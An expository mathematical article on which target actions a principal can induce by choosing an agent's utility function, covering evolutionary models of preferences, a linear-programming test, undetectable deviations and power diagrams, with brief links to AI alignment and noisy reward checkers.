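# Which optimal actions can be induced by some agent utility function

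## Choosing an agent's utility function to obtain a given action

A principal–agent problem arises when one party, the principal, depends on another, the agent, to act for her, and the two want or know different things. In the textbook case given by Robson and Robalino (2025) in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, a firm's owner sees its profits, which only roughly reflect the manager's effort, and designs a contract that gives the manager a reason to work for her profit. The Nobel Prize's *Contract Theory* (2016), written for the award to Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, presents such contracts as a way to deal with conflicting interests.

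In one variant of the problem, the principal chooses the agent's utility function instead of offering a contract. This gives her a more powerful instrument, and she pays the agent nothing. The utility function assigns a number to each possible result, and the agent takes the action that gives it the highest utility on average, given the information it has. Which actions the principal can obtain this way depends mostly on what she and the agent each know.

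### From pay to preferences

Holmstrom, in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), set out the standard model of pay. The agent chooses an effort that the principal cannot see, effort and luck together produce a sum of money, and a sharing rule fixes the agent's part of it. The rule must give the agent some minimum expected utility, or he will not take the job, and it must lead him to choose the effort the principal wants. These requirements conflict because he dislikes both effort and risk. His pay must vary with the outcome to motivate him, but he wants compensation for that variation. In one example, the agent repairs machines. If the principal could observe his effort, she would get an effort of 1 for a flat payment of ¼. When she sees only how long the machine keeps running, she gets an effort of ½, and her payments rise with the running time.

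Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, study the variant in which the principal chooses the agent's preferences. Their slides for a talk on the same work list three differences from the standard model. The principal can attach a reward to any action. The agent has no tastes of its own, such as a dislike of effort, for her to overcome. The principal also has information that she cannot communicate.

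The first two differences make her task much easier. She pays no wages and the agent has no job to refuse, so she can make its utility as large or as small as she likes. Doubling every utility, or adding ten to all of them, doesn't change the agent's choices. The difficulty comes entirely from the third difference. This difficulty is unusual in economics, because the agent would have no reason to distrust the information if it could receive it.

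This setting comes from economists interested in biology, who wanted to know why people desire food, sex and warmth for their own sake when natural selection rewards only offspring. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, describes this as a principal–agent problem with nature as the principal and the individual as the agent, a metaphor he credits to Ken Binmore, and remarks that this principal has "remarkable control over the agent". In reality, people inherit their utility functions, at least in part, and those whose utility functions lead them to leave more offspring come to dominate the population. Rayo and Robson model only the end point of this process, treating it as if a designer had picked the best utility function available.

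On this reading, the principal's information is whatever stayed constant long enough for selection to act on it, such as the value of fatty food. A child is not born knowing facts about nutrition, but it can be born liking fat. The agent's information is local, such as where the prey is today, how strong it looks, and what else there is to eat.

Robson and Robalino use a small calculation to show how an inherited preference can increase an individual's number of offspring. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B reverses these probabilities. An individual with no inborn preference tries each option once, commits to whichever did better, and tosses a coin if they tie. It commits to A only two times in three and averages 14/9 offspring from its choice. An individual born preferring A always chooses A and averages 5/3. A lifetime holds too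 few births to learn from, so the inherited preference substitutes for the experience of many ancestors.

Other papers build on the same metaphor but make different assumptions about the agent. For instance, in *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006), the agent has a fixed and imperfect way of turning signals into beliefs.

More recently, the question has come up for AI systems, whose objectives people do choose, though imperfectly. *Incomplete Contracts*, by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, draws parallels between the contracts economists study and the problem of getting an AI system to do what its designers intend. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that training can modify an AI's utility function, whereas most of economics takes utility functions as given. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*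 (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) assumes a less powerful designer, who does not know the agent's existing preferences and can only add rewards on top of them.

### The model and the order of moves

The state, σ, is whatever fact about the world makes one action better than another. The principal receives a signal s about the state and the agent receives a signal t, but neither signal necessarily reveals the state fully. The agent's action, x, and the state together determine the principal's payoff, y = ϕ(x, σ). In the biological interpretation, this payoff is the number of offspring, adjusted for quality.

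A posterior is the set of probabilities someone assigns to the states after seeing a signal. Expected utility is the average utility over the states, weighted by those probabilities. The target x\*(s, t) is the action with the highest expected payoff for a person who has seen both signals. Rayo and Robson assume that there is always exactly one such action.

Suppose an animal finds a fruit that is equally likely to be nourishing or toxic. Eating it yields a payoff of 1 if it is nourishing and −1 if it is toxic, and leaving it yields 0. The agent's signal t is the fruit's smell. The principal's signal s is the ancestral record of fruit of that colour, which is bad with probability 0.75 if the fruit is toxic and 0.25 if it is nourishing, and otherwise good. Given whether the fruit is nourishing or toxic, the smell and the record are independent.

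| Smell (t) | Chance of this smell if nourishing | Chance if toxic | Probability of nourishing, from smell alone | Probability of nourishing, from smell and a bad record | Target, bad record | Target, good record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.67 | eat | eat |
| Faint | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.33 | leave | eat |
| Sour | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.05 | leave | leave |

The fourth column comes from Bayes' rule. A sweet smell is six times as likely from a nourishing fruit as from a toxic one, so even odds become six to one, a probability of 0.86 that the fruit is nourishing. A bad record is three times as likely for a toxic fruit as for a nourishing one, which lowers the odds to two to one, a probability of 0.67. Eating is worthwhile when the probability exceeds one half, so the record changes the right action only when the smell is faint.

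The moves come in this order:

1. The principal sees s and chooses a utility function U.
2. The agent, equipped with U, sees t and forms its posterior.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.
4. The state and the action produce the payoff y, and with it the agent's utility.

The state can be determined either before or after the agent acts, as long as the agent's only information is t. It matters that the principal moves first and can't communicate with the agent afterwards, because what she knows can then affect the action only through U.

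### Why the target must be strictly best

The natural definition, that a utility function induces the target if the target maximises the agent's expected utility, would make every target inducible. If U is zero whatever happens, every action maximises expected utility, so we could not infer what the agent does from the fact that U induces the target.

So the definition has to be stricter. A target is inducible if some available U makes the prescribed action the agent's only best choice at every signal:

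E[U(x\*(s, t), y, s) | t] > E[U(x, y, s) | t] for every t and every other action x.

Here the bar means "given", and y on each side is the payoff that the action on that side would produce.

Economists often require less. In a technical note on whether an optimal sharing rule exists, Holmstrom assumes that an indifferent agent acts as the principal would prefer. This assumption is mild in his model, where both parties hold the same beliefs and the agent can work out which effort the principal would like. In the present problem, making this assumption would presuppose the answer, because an indifferent agent could follow x\*(s, t) for the principal's sake only if it knew s. The problem arises because the agent does not know s.

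Bergemann and colleagues mostly work with what they call partial implementability, which requires only that the target be one of the possible equilibria. This requirement is not trivial in general, because their agents have their own preferences and would follow them under a constant reward. But a designer who knew those preferences could cancel them with an equal and opposite reward. The agent would then be indifferent, and the target would count as implemented even though the agent had no reason to prefer it. For one of their examples, in which a weak AI system sets the rewards of a stronger one, they prove the stricter property that the human's favourite action is uniquely optimal.

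Making the prescribed action strictly optimal also protects against small errors in the agent's beliefs. With finitely many actions and signals, the prescribed action's expected utility exceeds that of the next-best action by at least some positive amount after every signal, and errors that are small relative to that amount don't change the agent's choice. When actions tie, even an arbitrarily small error can determine which one the agent chooses.

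### Four cases, three of them easy

Rayo and Robson distinguish four cases, according to whether the agent knows s and whether the utility function may depend on t. In all four, the agent knows t, and utility may depend on the action, the payoff and s.

| | Utility may depend on t | Utility may not depend on t |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent knows s** | U = y works; so does 1 for the prescribed action and 0 for any other | U = y works |
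| **Agent does not know s** | 1 for the prescribed action and 0 for any other works | No ready-made answer |

If an agent knows both signals and its utility is the principal's payoff, U = y, it maximises E[y | s, t]. This is the problem that defines the target, and it has a single solution, so the target is strictly best for the agent. For example, an animal that knew the fruit's record and cared only about offspring would need no special taste or distaste for the fruit.

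This fails on both counts as a description of people. Rayo and Robson give the example of mates with compatible immune systems, who have fitter children. People aren't born knowing that compatibility matters, and they can't inspect another person's immune system. But compatible mates seem to smell good, so people have apparently come to value the smell in itself.

Now suppose the agent doesn't know s, but the utility function can depend on t. The principal can set U = 1 if x = x\*(s, t) and U = 0 otherwise. The prescribed action then gives utility 1 and every other action gives 0, whatever the agent believes about the state. For a fruit with a bad record, utility is 1 for eating it after a sweet smell or leaving it after a faint or sour one, and 0 otherwise. Rayo and Robson call such an agent an automaton, since it doesn't need probabilities to choose.

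This solution is hard to write down because the principal has to foresee every signal the agent might receive and work out the right response to each. Robson and Robalino argue that local conditions are often too new for selection to have produced such a list. Even when the situations are familiar, the list gets long. In an example from Robson, an individual must choose between pairs drawn from N bundles of goods. Prescribing every choice takes N(N − 1)/2 instructions, while giving each bundle a utility takes only N numbers. For 100 bundles, that is 4,950 instructions compared with 100 numbers. People's utility does depend on t to some extent (a cold drink is pleasant when one is hot), but this falls far short of a complete list.

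The remaining case is an agent that does not know s and whose utility function cannot refer to t. It maximises E[U(x, y, s) | t], where s only sets the shape of the utility function. Neither of the easy solutions works here. The list of prescriptions is unavailable because it refers to t, and U = y makes the agent do what is best given t alone. That happens to be right when the record is good, but when the record is bad the animal still eats faint-smelling fruit. Its average payoff per fruit is then exactly zero, whereas the target would give 0.075.

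Rayo and Robson prove that U = y also fails for a broad class of problems in which a higher s makes higher states more likely and a higher state makes more of the action worthwhile. In these problems the target rises with s, but an agent that cares only about y cannot respond to s, so for any given t its choice is right for at most one value of s.

The fruit problem is solved if the agent's utility is the payoff minus a penalty of 0.5 for eating whenever the record is bad. The agent estimates that eating is worth 0.71 after a sweet smell, 0.2 after a faint one and −0.75 after a sour one, so with the penalty it eats only the sweet-smelling fruit, as it should. Any penalty between 0.2 and 0.71 would work, but at exactly 0.2 the agent is indifferent about faint-smelling fruit, and the target is no longer induced. A term that rewards or penalises the action itself, regardless of the outcome,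 is called an action bonus. Rayo and Robson construct one for the whole class of problems just described in their main theorem. In a later version of the paper, they conclude that how strongly people want something reflects not only how much it contributes to fitness but also how ignorant they are of its significance.

The remedy works only if the agent does not treat its distaste as evidence about the fruit. If the animal could infer from its dislike that the fruit's record is bad, it would count the record twice. It would then value a sweet fruit at 0.33 before the penalty and −0.17 after, and would leave food it ought to eat. The model excludes this inference by assuming that the posterior depends only on t, which seems reasonable for an inborn taste but less so for an agent that can study its own design.

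For some target behaviours, no utility function works. Suppose the ancestral record showed instead that toxic fruit of this colour imitates the sweet smell, so that the animal should eat only when the smell is faint. The animal does not know this, so its probabilities that the fruit is nourishing are still 0.86, 0.60 and 0.13. Whatever utilities the principal attaches to actions and payoffs, the animal's expected gain from eating is a straight-line function of that probability. If the line is above zero at 0.60, it is also above zero at 0.86 or 0.13, so an animal that eats the faint-smelling fruit will also eat the sweet or the sour fruit.

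## Testing whether any utility function can induce the target

With only two states, it was easy to see that no utility function could make the animal eat only the faint-smelling fruit. With more states and actions, it is harder to tell whether any utility function can induce a target. But if there are finitely many states, signals and actions, we can find out by solving a linear programme, which means maximising a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Ordinary software does this quickly.

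### The linear programme

The principal knows her signal s when she chooses the utility function, so she can solve a separate problem for each value of s. For a fixed s, let x\*(t) be the target and P(σ | t) the agent's posterior. The utility function U(x, σ) depends on the action x and the state σ. This gives the principal more freedom than a utility function of x and the payoff y, because y = ϕ(x, σ) is determined by x and σ. So a target that fails this test also fails when utility can depend only on x and y.

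The unknowns are the numbers U(x, σ). They must satisfy one inequality for every signal t and every action x other than the prescribed one:

Σσ P(σ | t) [U(x\*(t), σ) − U(x, σ)] ≥ 1

Inducibility only requires the left side to be positive, but if the smallest margin is positive, the principal can rescale the utilities to raise it to 1. In the original fruit problem with a bad record, the penalty of 0.5 for eating gave margins of 0.21, 0.3 and 1.25 after the sweet, faint and sour smells. Multiplying the utilities by five raises these to 1.07, 1.5 and 6.25, which satisfy the inequalities.

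We can get an answer even when no solution exists by replacing the 1 with an unknown margin m of at most 1 and maximising m. Setting every utility to zero always achieves m = 0, and scaling up the utilities can raise any positive margin to 1. The maximum is therefore 1 if the target is inducible and 0 if it isn't.

With 100 signals, 10 actions and 20 states, there are 200 utilities to find and 900 inequalities to satisfy, which is a small problem for a computer. Bergemann and colleagues note that in their more general model, too, a linear programme can decide in polynomial time whether a designer can implement a given policy. Finding the best implementable policy is harder, because the number of candidate policies grows exponentially with the number of signals.

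### Undetectable deviations

When no solution exists, the reason is always a specific deviation. A deviation is any rule under which the agent, after at least one signal, sometimes takes an action other than the prescribed one. The rule can be random, as in "after a sour smell, eat one time in four". A deviation is undetectable if it doesn't change the joint distribution of action and state, which is the probability of each action occurring together with each state. These probabilities are the agent's own, calculated from its posteriors and how often it expects each signal.

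The target is inducible exactly when no deviation is undetectable.

If the target has an undetectable deviation, no utility function can induce it. The agent's average utility is the sum, over all pairs of action and state, of the pair's probability times its utility. An undetectable deviation changes none of these probabilities, so it gives the agent the same average utility as the target for every utility function U. But if U induced the target, the prescribed action would be the only best choice after every signal, and any deviation would lower the average.

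To prove the other direction, we start with a single swap, in which the agent sees t and takes x instead of x\*(t). The swap changes the probabilities of some pairs of action and state. We list these changes, with one entry per pair, and treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension per pair. Every deviation is a weighted mixture of swaps, and it is undetectable when the changes cancel, which puts the mixture at the origin. If there are no undetectable deviations, the set of all weighted averages of these points misses the origin, so a flat surface separates the set from the origin. The equation of that surface has one coefficient for each pair, and these coefficients, with the right sign, are utilities under which every swap lowers the agent's expected utility.

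This result is a theorem of the alternative, which means that exactly one of two systems has a solution. Here, the solution is either a utility function that induces the target or an undetectable deviation. Software that solves the linear programme can return whichever exists.

The result doesn't depend on how often the agent expects each signal, as long as it expects each one sometimes. If one signal becomes twice as common, deviating half as often after it has the same effect on the joint distribution.

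Rahman (2011), in *Detecting Profitable Deviations*, proved a closely related theorem for an agent who reports private information and receives payments. He explains it with an imaginary game in which the principal picks a payment scheme, the agent picks a way of misreporting, and the principal pays the agent whatever it gains by misreporting. If the agent moves first, the principal needs to deter only one deviation, which is easy if that deviation is detectable. She charges the agent for the combinations of report and evidence that the deviation makes more common, pays it for those that become rarer, and increases both amounts until the deviation loses money. By the minimax theorem, the order of moves doesn't matter in a finite game of this type. So if the principal can deter each deviation with its own scheme, she can deter all of them with a single scheme. Obara and Rahman (2006), in *Secret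 Contracts for Efficient Partnerships*, had earlier pointed to the same duality between what a contract can enforce and what the available evidence can identify.

### When every target is inducible

When the posteriors are linearly independent, the principal can tell without solving anything that every target is inducible. Linear independence means that no posterior is a weighted sum of the others, even with negative weights.

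To see why, consider any deviation and one action, A. The deviation changes how often the agent takes A after each signal. The resulting change in the joint probabilities of A and the states is a sum of the posteriors, each weighted by the change in frequency after that signal. If the deviation is undetectable, this sum is zero. Because the posteriors are linearly independent, every weight must then be zero, so the agent takes A exactly as often after each signal as under the target. The same holds for every other action, so the deviation is identical to the target.

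Rayo and Robson reach the same condition by imposing a stronger requirement than necessary. They look for a utility function whose expected value given t alone equals the principal's expected payoff given both signals, for every action and not just the best one. With as many signals as states, there is exactly one solution if the matrix of posteriors is non-singular, as almost every matrix is. With fewer signals than states, there are many solutions if the posteriors are linearly independent.

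With more signals than states, the posteriors are linearly dependent, so some weighted sum of them is zero even though not all the weights are. If there are at least two actions, A and B, some target always fails. One such target prescribes A after the signals with positive weights and B after those with negative weights. Because the positive and negative parts of the sum cancel, the agent can swap A for B after the first group and B for A after the second, each in proportion to the weights, without changing the joint distribution of actions and states.

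Other targets may still be inducible. In the fruit problem, the posteriors are dependent because there are three smells and only two states, yet the target of eating only the sweet-smelling fruit is inducible. When there are only two actions, A and B, a target is inducible exactly when no weighted average of the posteriors at which it assigns A equals a weighted average of those at which it assigns B.

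### A target that fails

Suppose there are two states, H and L, and two actions, A and B. The principal gets 1 if the agent takes A in state H or B in state L, and 0 otherwise. The agent receives one of three equally likely signals, after which it assigns a probability of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 to state H, depending on the signal. The principal's signal takes two values, s and s′, which are equally likely after each of the agent's signals.

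| Agent's signal | Agent's probability of H | Probability of H given s | Probability of H given s′ | Target at s | Target at s′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | A | B |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | B | A |
| High | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | A | B |

These numbers are consistent because the agent's probability in each row is the average of the probabilities given s and s′, as it has to be. For example, 0.4 is midway between 0.7 and 0.1. If s were more likely, the first-row number for s′ would have to be below 0.1 to keep the average at 0.4, and if s had a probability above 4/7, it would have to be negative.

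At s, the target prescribes A when the probability of H is 0.4, B when it is 0.5, and A when it is 0.6. No utility function can induce this, for the same reason that none can induce eating only the faint-smelling fruit. The agent's expected gain from taking A instead of B is a straight-line function of the probability of H, so if it is positive at both 0.4 and 0.6, it is also positive at 0.5, and the agent would take A there too.

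In the undetectable deviation, the agent takes A after the middle signal and tosses a coin between A and B after the low or high signal. Under the target, the agent expects to take A in state H with probability 1/3, A in state L with probability 1/3, and B in each state with probability 1/6. Under the deviation, the middle signal contributes 1/6 to the probability of A in state H, and the low and high signals together contribute (0.4 + 0.6)/6 = 1/6, so the total is still 1/3. The other three probabilities are unchanged.

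An observer who knew s and watched for long enough would notice the deviation, because given s, B occurs with L 23% of the time under the target and 8% under the deviation. But a utility function influences the agent only through what the agent expects, and the agent expects no difference between the two. So the principal can't use her knowledge of the frequencies to discourage the deviation.

Two actions and three signals give eight deterministic rules, and only two fail the test. The table shows the principal's average payoff from each at s.

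| Action after low, middle, high signal | Principal's payoff | Inducible? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, A (the target) | 0.733 | No |
| A, A, A | 0.600 | Yes |
| B, B, A | 0.600 | Yes |
| A, B, B | 0.533 | Yes |
| B, A, A | 0.467 | Yes |
| A, A, B | 0.400 | Yes |
| B, B, B | 0.400 | Yes |
| B, A, B | 0.267 | No |

The best payoff the principal can induce is 0.6, compared with 0.733 under the target. One way to get 0.6 is to have the agent take A whatever it sees, which makes no use of its information. At s′ the target is B, A, B, which no utility function can induce either. The best inducible rule there is B, A, A, with a payoff of 0.667. Averaged over her two signals, the principal can get 0.633. An agent that maximised her payoff, U = y, would get her 0.567, so designing the utility function recovers two fifths of the payoff she loses because the agent doesn't know s.

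The share of rules that are inducible falls as the number of signals grows. With two states, two actions and n signals that all lead to different posteriors, an inducible rule can switch action at most once as the probability of H rises. Therefore 2n of the 2ⁿ possible rules are inducible, which is 20 of 1,024 for ten signals.

The principal does this badly even though her utility function can depend on both the action and the state. In a classification by Bergemann and colleagues, a designer who can put a price on every pair of action and state obtains the first best, the outcome she would choose if incentives were no obstacle. But they assume that the designer and the agent agree about how states produce signals, even if they disagree about how likely each state is. In this example, the principal and the agent also disagree about how states produce signals. The agent thinks that state H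 produces the middle signal one time in three, but given s it does so only one time in six.

### Why the agent can't be made to prefer a random choice

Suppose the principal wants the agent to toss a coin between A and B after some signal. The expected utility of the toss is midway between those of A and B. If the agent strictly prefers one action, it does better by taking that action. If it is indifferent, either action is as good as the toss, so the toss is not its only best choice. A target that prescribes a random choice is therefore never inducible in the strict sense.

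Letting the agent see the coin before acting doesn't help. "Middle signal, heads" and "middle signal, tails" are then separate signals with the same posterior but different prescribed actions, and the agent can swap those actions without changing the joint distribution of action and state. The utility function would have to depend on the coin's outcome to make the agent follow it.

In this model the principal does no worse by ruling out randomness, because her payoff from a coin toss between two actions is also an average, so one of the actions must do at least as well. Bergemann and colleagues likewise find that, under their weaker definition of implementation, the designer does no worse without randomness. The restriction would matter if the principal valued unpredictability in itself. For example, random rounds make a guard harder for a burglar to anticipate, but a guard who is indifferent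 between routes has no reason to keep varying them.

### Convex cells of beliefs

The same mathematics appears in research on how to pay forecasters for honest answers. In Lambert and Shoham (2009), a principal asks a multiple-choice question about an uncertain event and pays according to the chosen answer and what happens. The answer corresponds to the agent's action and the event to the state, so the payment is a function U(x, σ). The principal wants to know which questions have a payment function that makes the correct answer the most profitable.

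*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) studies these questions by looking at the set of beliefs at which each answer is correct, which we call its cell. Every cell must be convex because, by the straight-line argument above, an answer that is correct at two beliefs is also correct at every mixture of them. With two states, a belief is a single probability and a convex cell is an interval. The target A, B, A puts 0.4 and 0.6 in A's cell and 0.5 in B's, so A's cell is not an interval.

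Limiting the agent to three beliefs doesn't help induce the target. Frongillo and Kash prove that any payment rule that makes honest reports optimal on a limited set of beliefs extends to one that does so on every mixture of those beliefs. In their example, people think only in whole percentages, and the possible rules are exactly the same as without that restriction.

Convex cells are enough with two states, but not with three or more. Suppose there are three states, 1, 2 and 3, and the agent receives either a strong or a weak hint about one of them. A strong hint gives that state a probability of 2/3 and each of the others 1/6. A weak hint gives it 1/2 and each of the others 1/4. The target is as follows.

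| State hinted at | Strong hint | Weak hint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B |
| 2 | B | C |
| 3 | C | A |

No utility function induces this target, even though we could draw a convex cell around each action's two beliefs without any overlap, because the line segments joining the pairs don't touch. As a strong hint of state 1 weakens, the agent must prefer A to B when the probability of state 1 is 2/3, and B to A when it is 1/2. Expected utility changes at a constant rate along this path, so the agent prefers B to A by even more at 1/3, where all the states are equally likely. The same reasoning for states 2 and 3 shows that it must also prefer C to B and A to C at this belief. These preferences form a cycle, so no expected utilities can satisfy all three.

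The undetectable deviation is to take the strong hint's action whenever the hint is weak, and the weak hint's action half the time when the hint is strong. If all six hints are equally common, every action occurs with every state as often as before.

With finitely many actions, some utility function can induce the target if and only if the cells form a power diagram, a condition Frongillo and Kash extend from Lambert and Shoham. A power diagram gives each action a weight and a point in the space of beliefs, called its site. Each belief belongs to the action for which the squared distance to the site, minus the weight, is smallest. If all the weights are equal, each belief belongs to the action with the nearest site.

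Expanding the squared distance shows its connection to expected utility. The squared distance from a belief b to a site p is |p|² − 2p·b + |b|². The last term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the comparison, and the other terms are linear in b, as expected utility is. The principal can therefore compute the utilities from the diagram. In each state, an action's utility is twice the corresponding coordinate of its site, plus its weight, minus |p|². Conversely, every utility function divides the space of beliefs into a power diagram.

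One of their illustrations is a partition into convex polygons in which two neighbours share only part of a side. The cells are convex, but neighbours in a power diagram always meet along whole sides, so no payment rule produces this partition. They also describe a linear programme that detects power diagrams, whose unknowns are the sites and the weights. The principal's problem involves only a finite list of posteriors, so the simpler programme given earlier is enough. A target passes it exactly when some power diagram has every posterior strictly inside the cell of its prescribed action.

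Convexity matters again when the answer is a continuous statistic, such as a mean. According to an abstract from Caltech's *Bray Theory Workshop*, payments that give strict incentives to report such a statistic truthfully exist if and only if, for each value of the statistic, the set of beliefs with that value is convex.

### Reports compared with actions

In Rahman's theorem, unlike the one above, the agent has preferences of its own, so an undetectable deviation does no harm unless the agent gains from it. With finitely many types of agent, the principal can obtain honest reports exactly when every undetectable deviation is unprofitable. We can get from this to the strict requirement used here by considering an agent that gains one unit of utility from every departure from the target. A payment scheme that deters this agent gives an agent without such preferences a margin of at least 1,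 the same number that appears in the linear programme.

With infinitely many types, payments may fail to deter every profitable deviation even if each one is detectable. In one of Rahman's examples, types range over all probabilities from 0 to 1, and every type above 0 gains one unit by reporting 0. A type of 0.001 barely changes the evidence by reporting 0, but it gains as much as any other type, and no payment scheme deters all the types at once. Rahman shows that deterring every deviation requires each one's gain to be at most some fixed multiple of its effect on the evidence. A similar difficulty arises here if the posteriors fill an interval and the target switches from B to A within it. The margin then shrinks to zero near the switch, so the principal can't require a margin of 1 everywhere.

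The other difference is that Rahman's payments depend on the agent's report, whereas here utility depends on its action. This can affect whether the target is inducible, but only when several signals call for the same action, because otherwise the action identifies the signal. Rahman gives an example with three types whose probabilities for one of two outcomes are 0, ½ and 1. The middle type is the average of the others, as in the A, B, A problem, but every misreport is detectable. For example, if a middle type reports 1, the outcome no longer occurs with every report of 1, and no other misreport can offset this. In the A, B, A problem, the low and high signals both lead to A, so utility can't depend on which of the two the agent received, and the agent can balance a departure after one against a departure after the other.

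Suppose A came in two versions that were equally good for the principal, and the utility function could distinguish them. Let the first version give the agent −11 in state H and 9 in state L, the second 9 in H and −11 in L, and B 0 in both. When the probability of H is 0.4, the agent's expected utility is 1 from the first version and −3 from the second. At 0.5 it is −1 from both, and at 0.6 it is −3 from the first and 1 from the second. So the agent takes the first version of A after the low signal, B after the middle one, and the second version of A after the high one, as the principal wanted.

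## Building a utility function that carries the designer's knowledge

The linear programme finds a working utility function whenever one exists, but it returns only a table of numbers. In many problems the principal can instead write down a formula that shows how her knowledge enters the agent's preferences. There are three such formulas, which differ in what she must know and what the utility function must depend on.

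### Matching the principal's expected payoffs

One approach is to meet Rayo and Robson's stronger requirement, that the agent value every action exactly as the principal would if she had both signals. For a fixed s, this gives one equation for each action x and signal t:

Σσ P(σ | t) U(x, σ) = Σσ P(σ | s, t) ϕ(x, σ)

The principal can solve these equations whenever the agent's posteriors are linearly independent. The agent then ranks all the actions as the principal would, with the target action first.

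The solution can look strange. Suppose again that there are two states, H and L, and the principal gets 1 if the agent takes A in H or B in L, and 0 otherwise. The agent reads a gauge and assigns H a probability of 0.4 after a low reading and 0.6 after a high one. The principal knows that the gauge reads backwards, so given her signal s, the probability of H is 0.7 after a low reading and 0.3 after a high one. She therefore wants A after a low reading and B after a high one, which is the opposite of what an agent with U = y would do.

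For action A, the equations are:

0.4 U(A, H) + 0.6 U(A, L) = 0.7

0.6 U(A, H) + 0.4 U(A, L) = 0.3

Adding the two equations gives U(A, H) + U(A, L) = 1. Subtracting the first from the second and dividing by 0.2 gives U(A, L) − U(A, H) = 2. So U(A, H) = −0.5 and U(A, L) = 1.5. The same steps for B give U(B, H) = 1.5 and U(B, L) = −0.5.

| | State H | State L |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's payoff from A | 1 | 0 |
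| Agent's utility from A | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Principal's payoff from B | 0 | 1 |
| Agent's utility from B | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The agent likes exactly the outcomes that the principal dislikes. After a low reading, it takes A because it thinks L is likely and A gives it high utility in L. The principal wants A because H is in fact more likely. The agent's mistaken belief and reversed preference cancel out, so it takes the action the principal wants. It expects a utility of 0.7 from this choice but gets 0.1 on average, so an agent that learned from its results would stop making it.

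The closer the posteriors are, the larger the utilities have to be. In this example, the gap between the posteriors is 0.2, and an action's utilities in the two states differ by 0.4 divided by that gap. If the posteriors were 0.49 and 0.51, A's utility would have to be −9.5 in H and 10.5 in L.

In machine learning, *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) uses the same kind of equations to learn from data that contain errors. Suppose a program learns to separate spam from other email, and one label in five is wrong. Normally it would lose 0 points for an answer that matches the label and 1 point for one that doesn't. The corrected losses are −1/3 and 4/3. A right answer matches the label 80% of the time, so on average it loses 0 and a wrong answer loses 1, as they would with perfect labels.

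They measure the difficulty of learning by how much the largest score grows. Their bound on the program's error grows in proportion to that score and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. If the largest score rises from 1 to 4/3, the program therefore needs about 1.8 times as many examples to keep the same bound. If 45% of the labels are wrong, the largest score is 5.5, and the program needs about 30 times as many examples as it would with a score of 1.

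A similar problem arises when developers train AI models with an automatic checker that rewards the answers it marks as correct. If the checker passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 30% of right ones, right answers earn 0.7 on average and wrong ones 0.1. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives the general rule that errors multiply the training signal by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, or 0.6 here. This factor is the determinant of the matrix of marking probabilities. In the gauge example, the determinant of the matrix of posteriors has an absolute value equal to the gap of 0.2. When a determinant is zero, the equations have no unique solution.

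Economists have long used differences in belief this way to design sales contracts. *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2019) sets out the classic argument, which Crémer and McLean made in the 1980s. A seller faces several types of buyer with different beliefs. To each type's contract she adds a bet that costs that type nothing on average but costs every other type something. For example, a bet that costs 3 in H and pays 2 in L averages zero for a buyer who gives H a probability of 0.4, but costs a buyer who gives it 0.6 an average of 1. By raising the stakes, the seller can make each contract as unattractive as she likes to the wrong buyers.

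This argument requires only that no type's belief is a weighted average of the others', with no negative weights, which is a weaker condition than linear independence. If there are at least as many states as types, almost all sets of beliefs satisfy it. The stakes may have to be very large, which is a problem when people have to pay them. Bergemann and colleagues apply the argument to groups of AI agents, with bets on what the other agents report, and point out that rewards for an AI can be free and unlimited.

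With continuous states and signals, the principal's sum becomes an integral, and Rayo and Robson warn that a solution may not exist. If the agent's posterior is a bell curve whose centre moves with t, averaging over it makes expected utility change smoothly with t, whatever the utility function. No utility function can then match an expected payoff that jumps at some value of t. Lopomo and colleagues give a related example from sales contracts, with a continuum of types, in which the seller can bring every buyer's surplus as close to zero as she likes but can't make them all exactly zero.

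### Weighting payoffs by likelihood

In the gauge example, the principal's signal changed the meaning of the agent's. Often the two signals are just separate pieces of evidence about the same state, like the smell of a fruit and the ancestral record for its colour. In that case s and t are independent given the state, and the principal can use a simpler formula:

U(x, σ) = ϕ(x, σ) · P(s | σ)

She multiplies her payoff in each state by the probability that this state would have produced the signal she saw. To see why this works, we start from Bayes' rule. Because the signals are independent given the state, it takes this form:

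P(σ | s, t) = P(σ | t) · P(s | σ) / P(s | t)

The agent's expected utility from x is the sum over states of P(σ | t) · P(s | σ) · ϕ(x, σ). By Bayes' rule, this equals

E[U(x, σ) | t] = P(s | t) · E[y | s, t]

The factor P(s | t) is positive and doesn't depend on the action, so the agent ranks the actions as someone with both signals would. If the target is strictly best for the principal, it is therefore strictly best for the agent too.

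For a fruit with a bad record, the weights are 0.25 if it is nourishing and 0.75 if it is toxic. Eating therefore gives the animal a utility of 0.25 or −0.75, and leaving the fruit gives 0.

| Smell | Agent's expected utility from eating | Probability of a bad record given the smell | Principal's expected payoff from eating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet | 0.107 | 0.321 | 0.33 |
| Faint | −0.150 | 0.450 | −0.33 |
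| Sour | −0.625 | 0.688 | −0.91 |

In each row, the first number is the product of the other two. The animal eats only the sweet-smelling fruit, as it should. Matching the expected payoffs exactly is impossible here, because three smells give three equations for the two utilities of eating, and no pair of numbers satisfies all three. Likelihood weighting avoids this problem by matching the payoffs only up to a positive factor, which can differ for each smell.

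This animal has no distaste for the fruit, but it minds being ill three times as much as it enjoys a good meal. It therefore eats whenever it believes the fruit is more than 75% likely to be nourishing. The earlier penalty of 0.5 for eating gives the same cutoff. Other penalties that work for these three smells could lead to mistakes with a new smell that indicated a different probability of nourishment.

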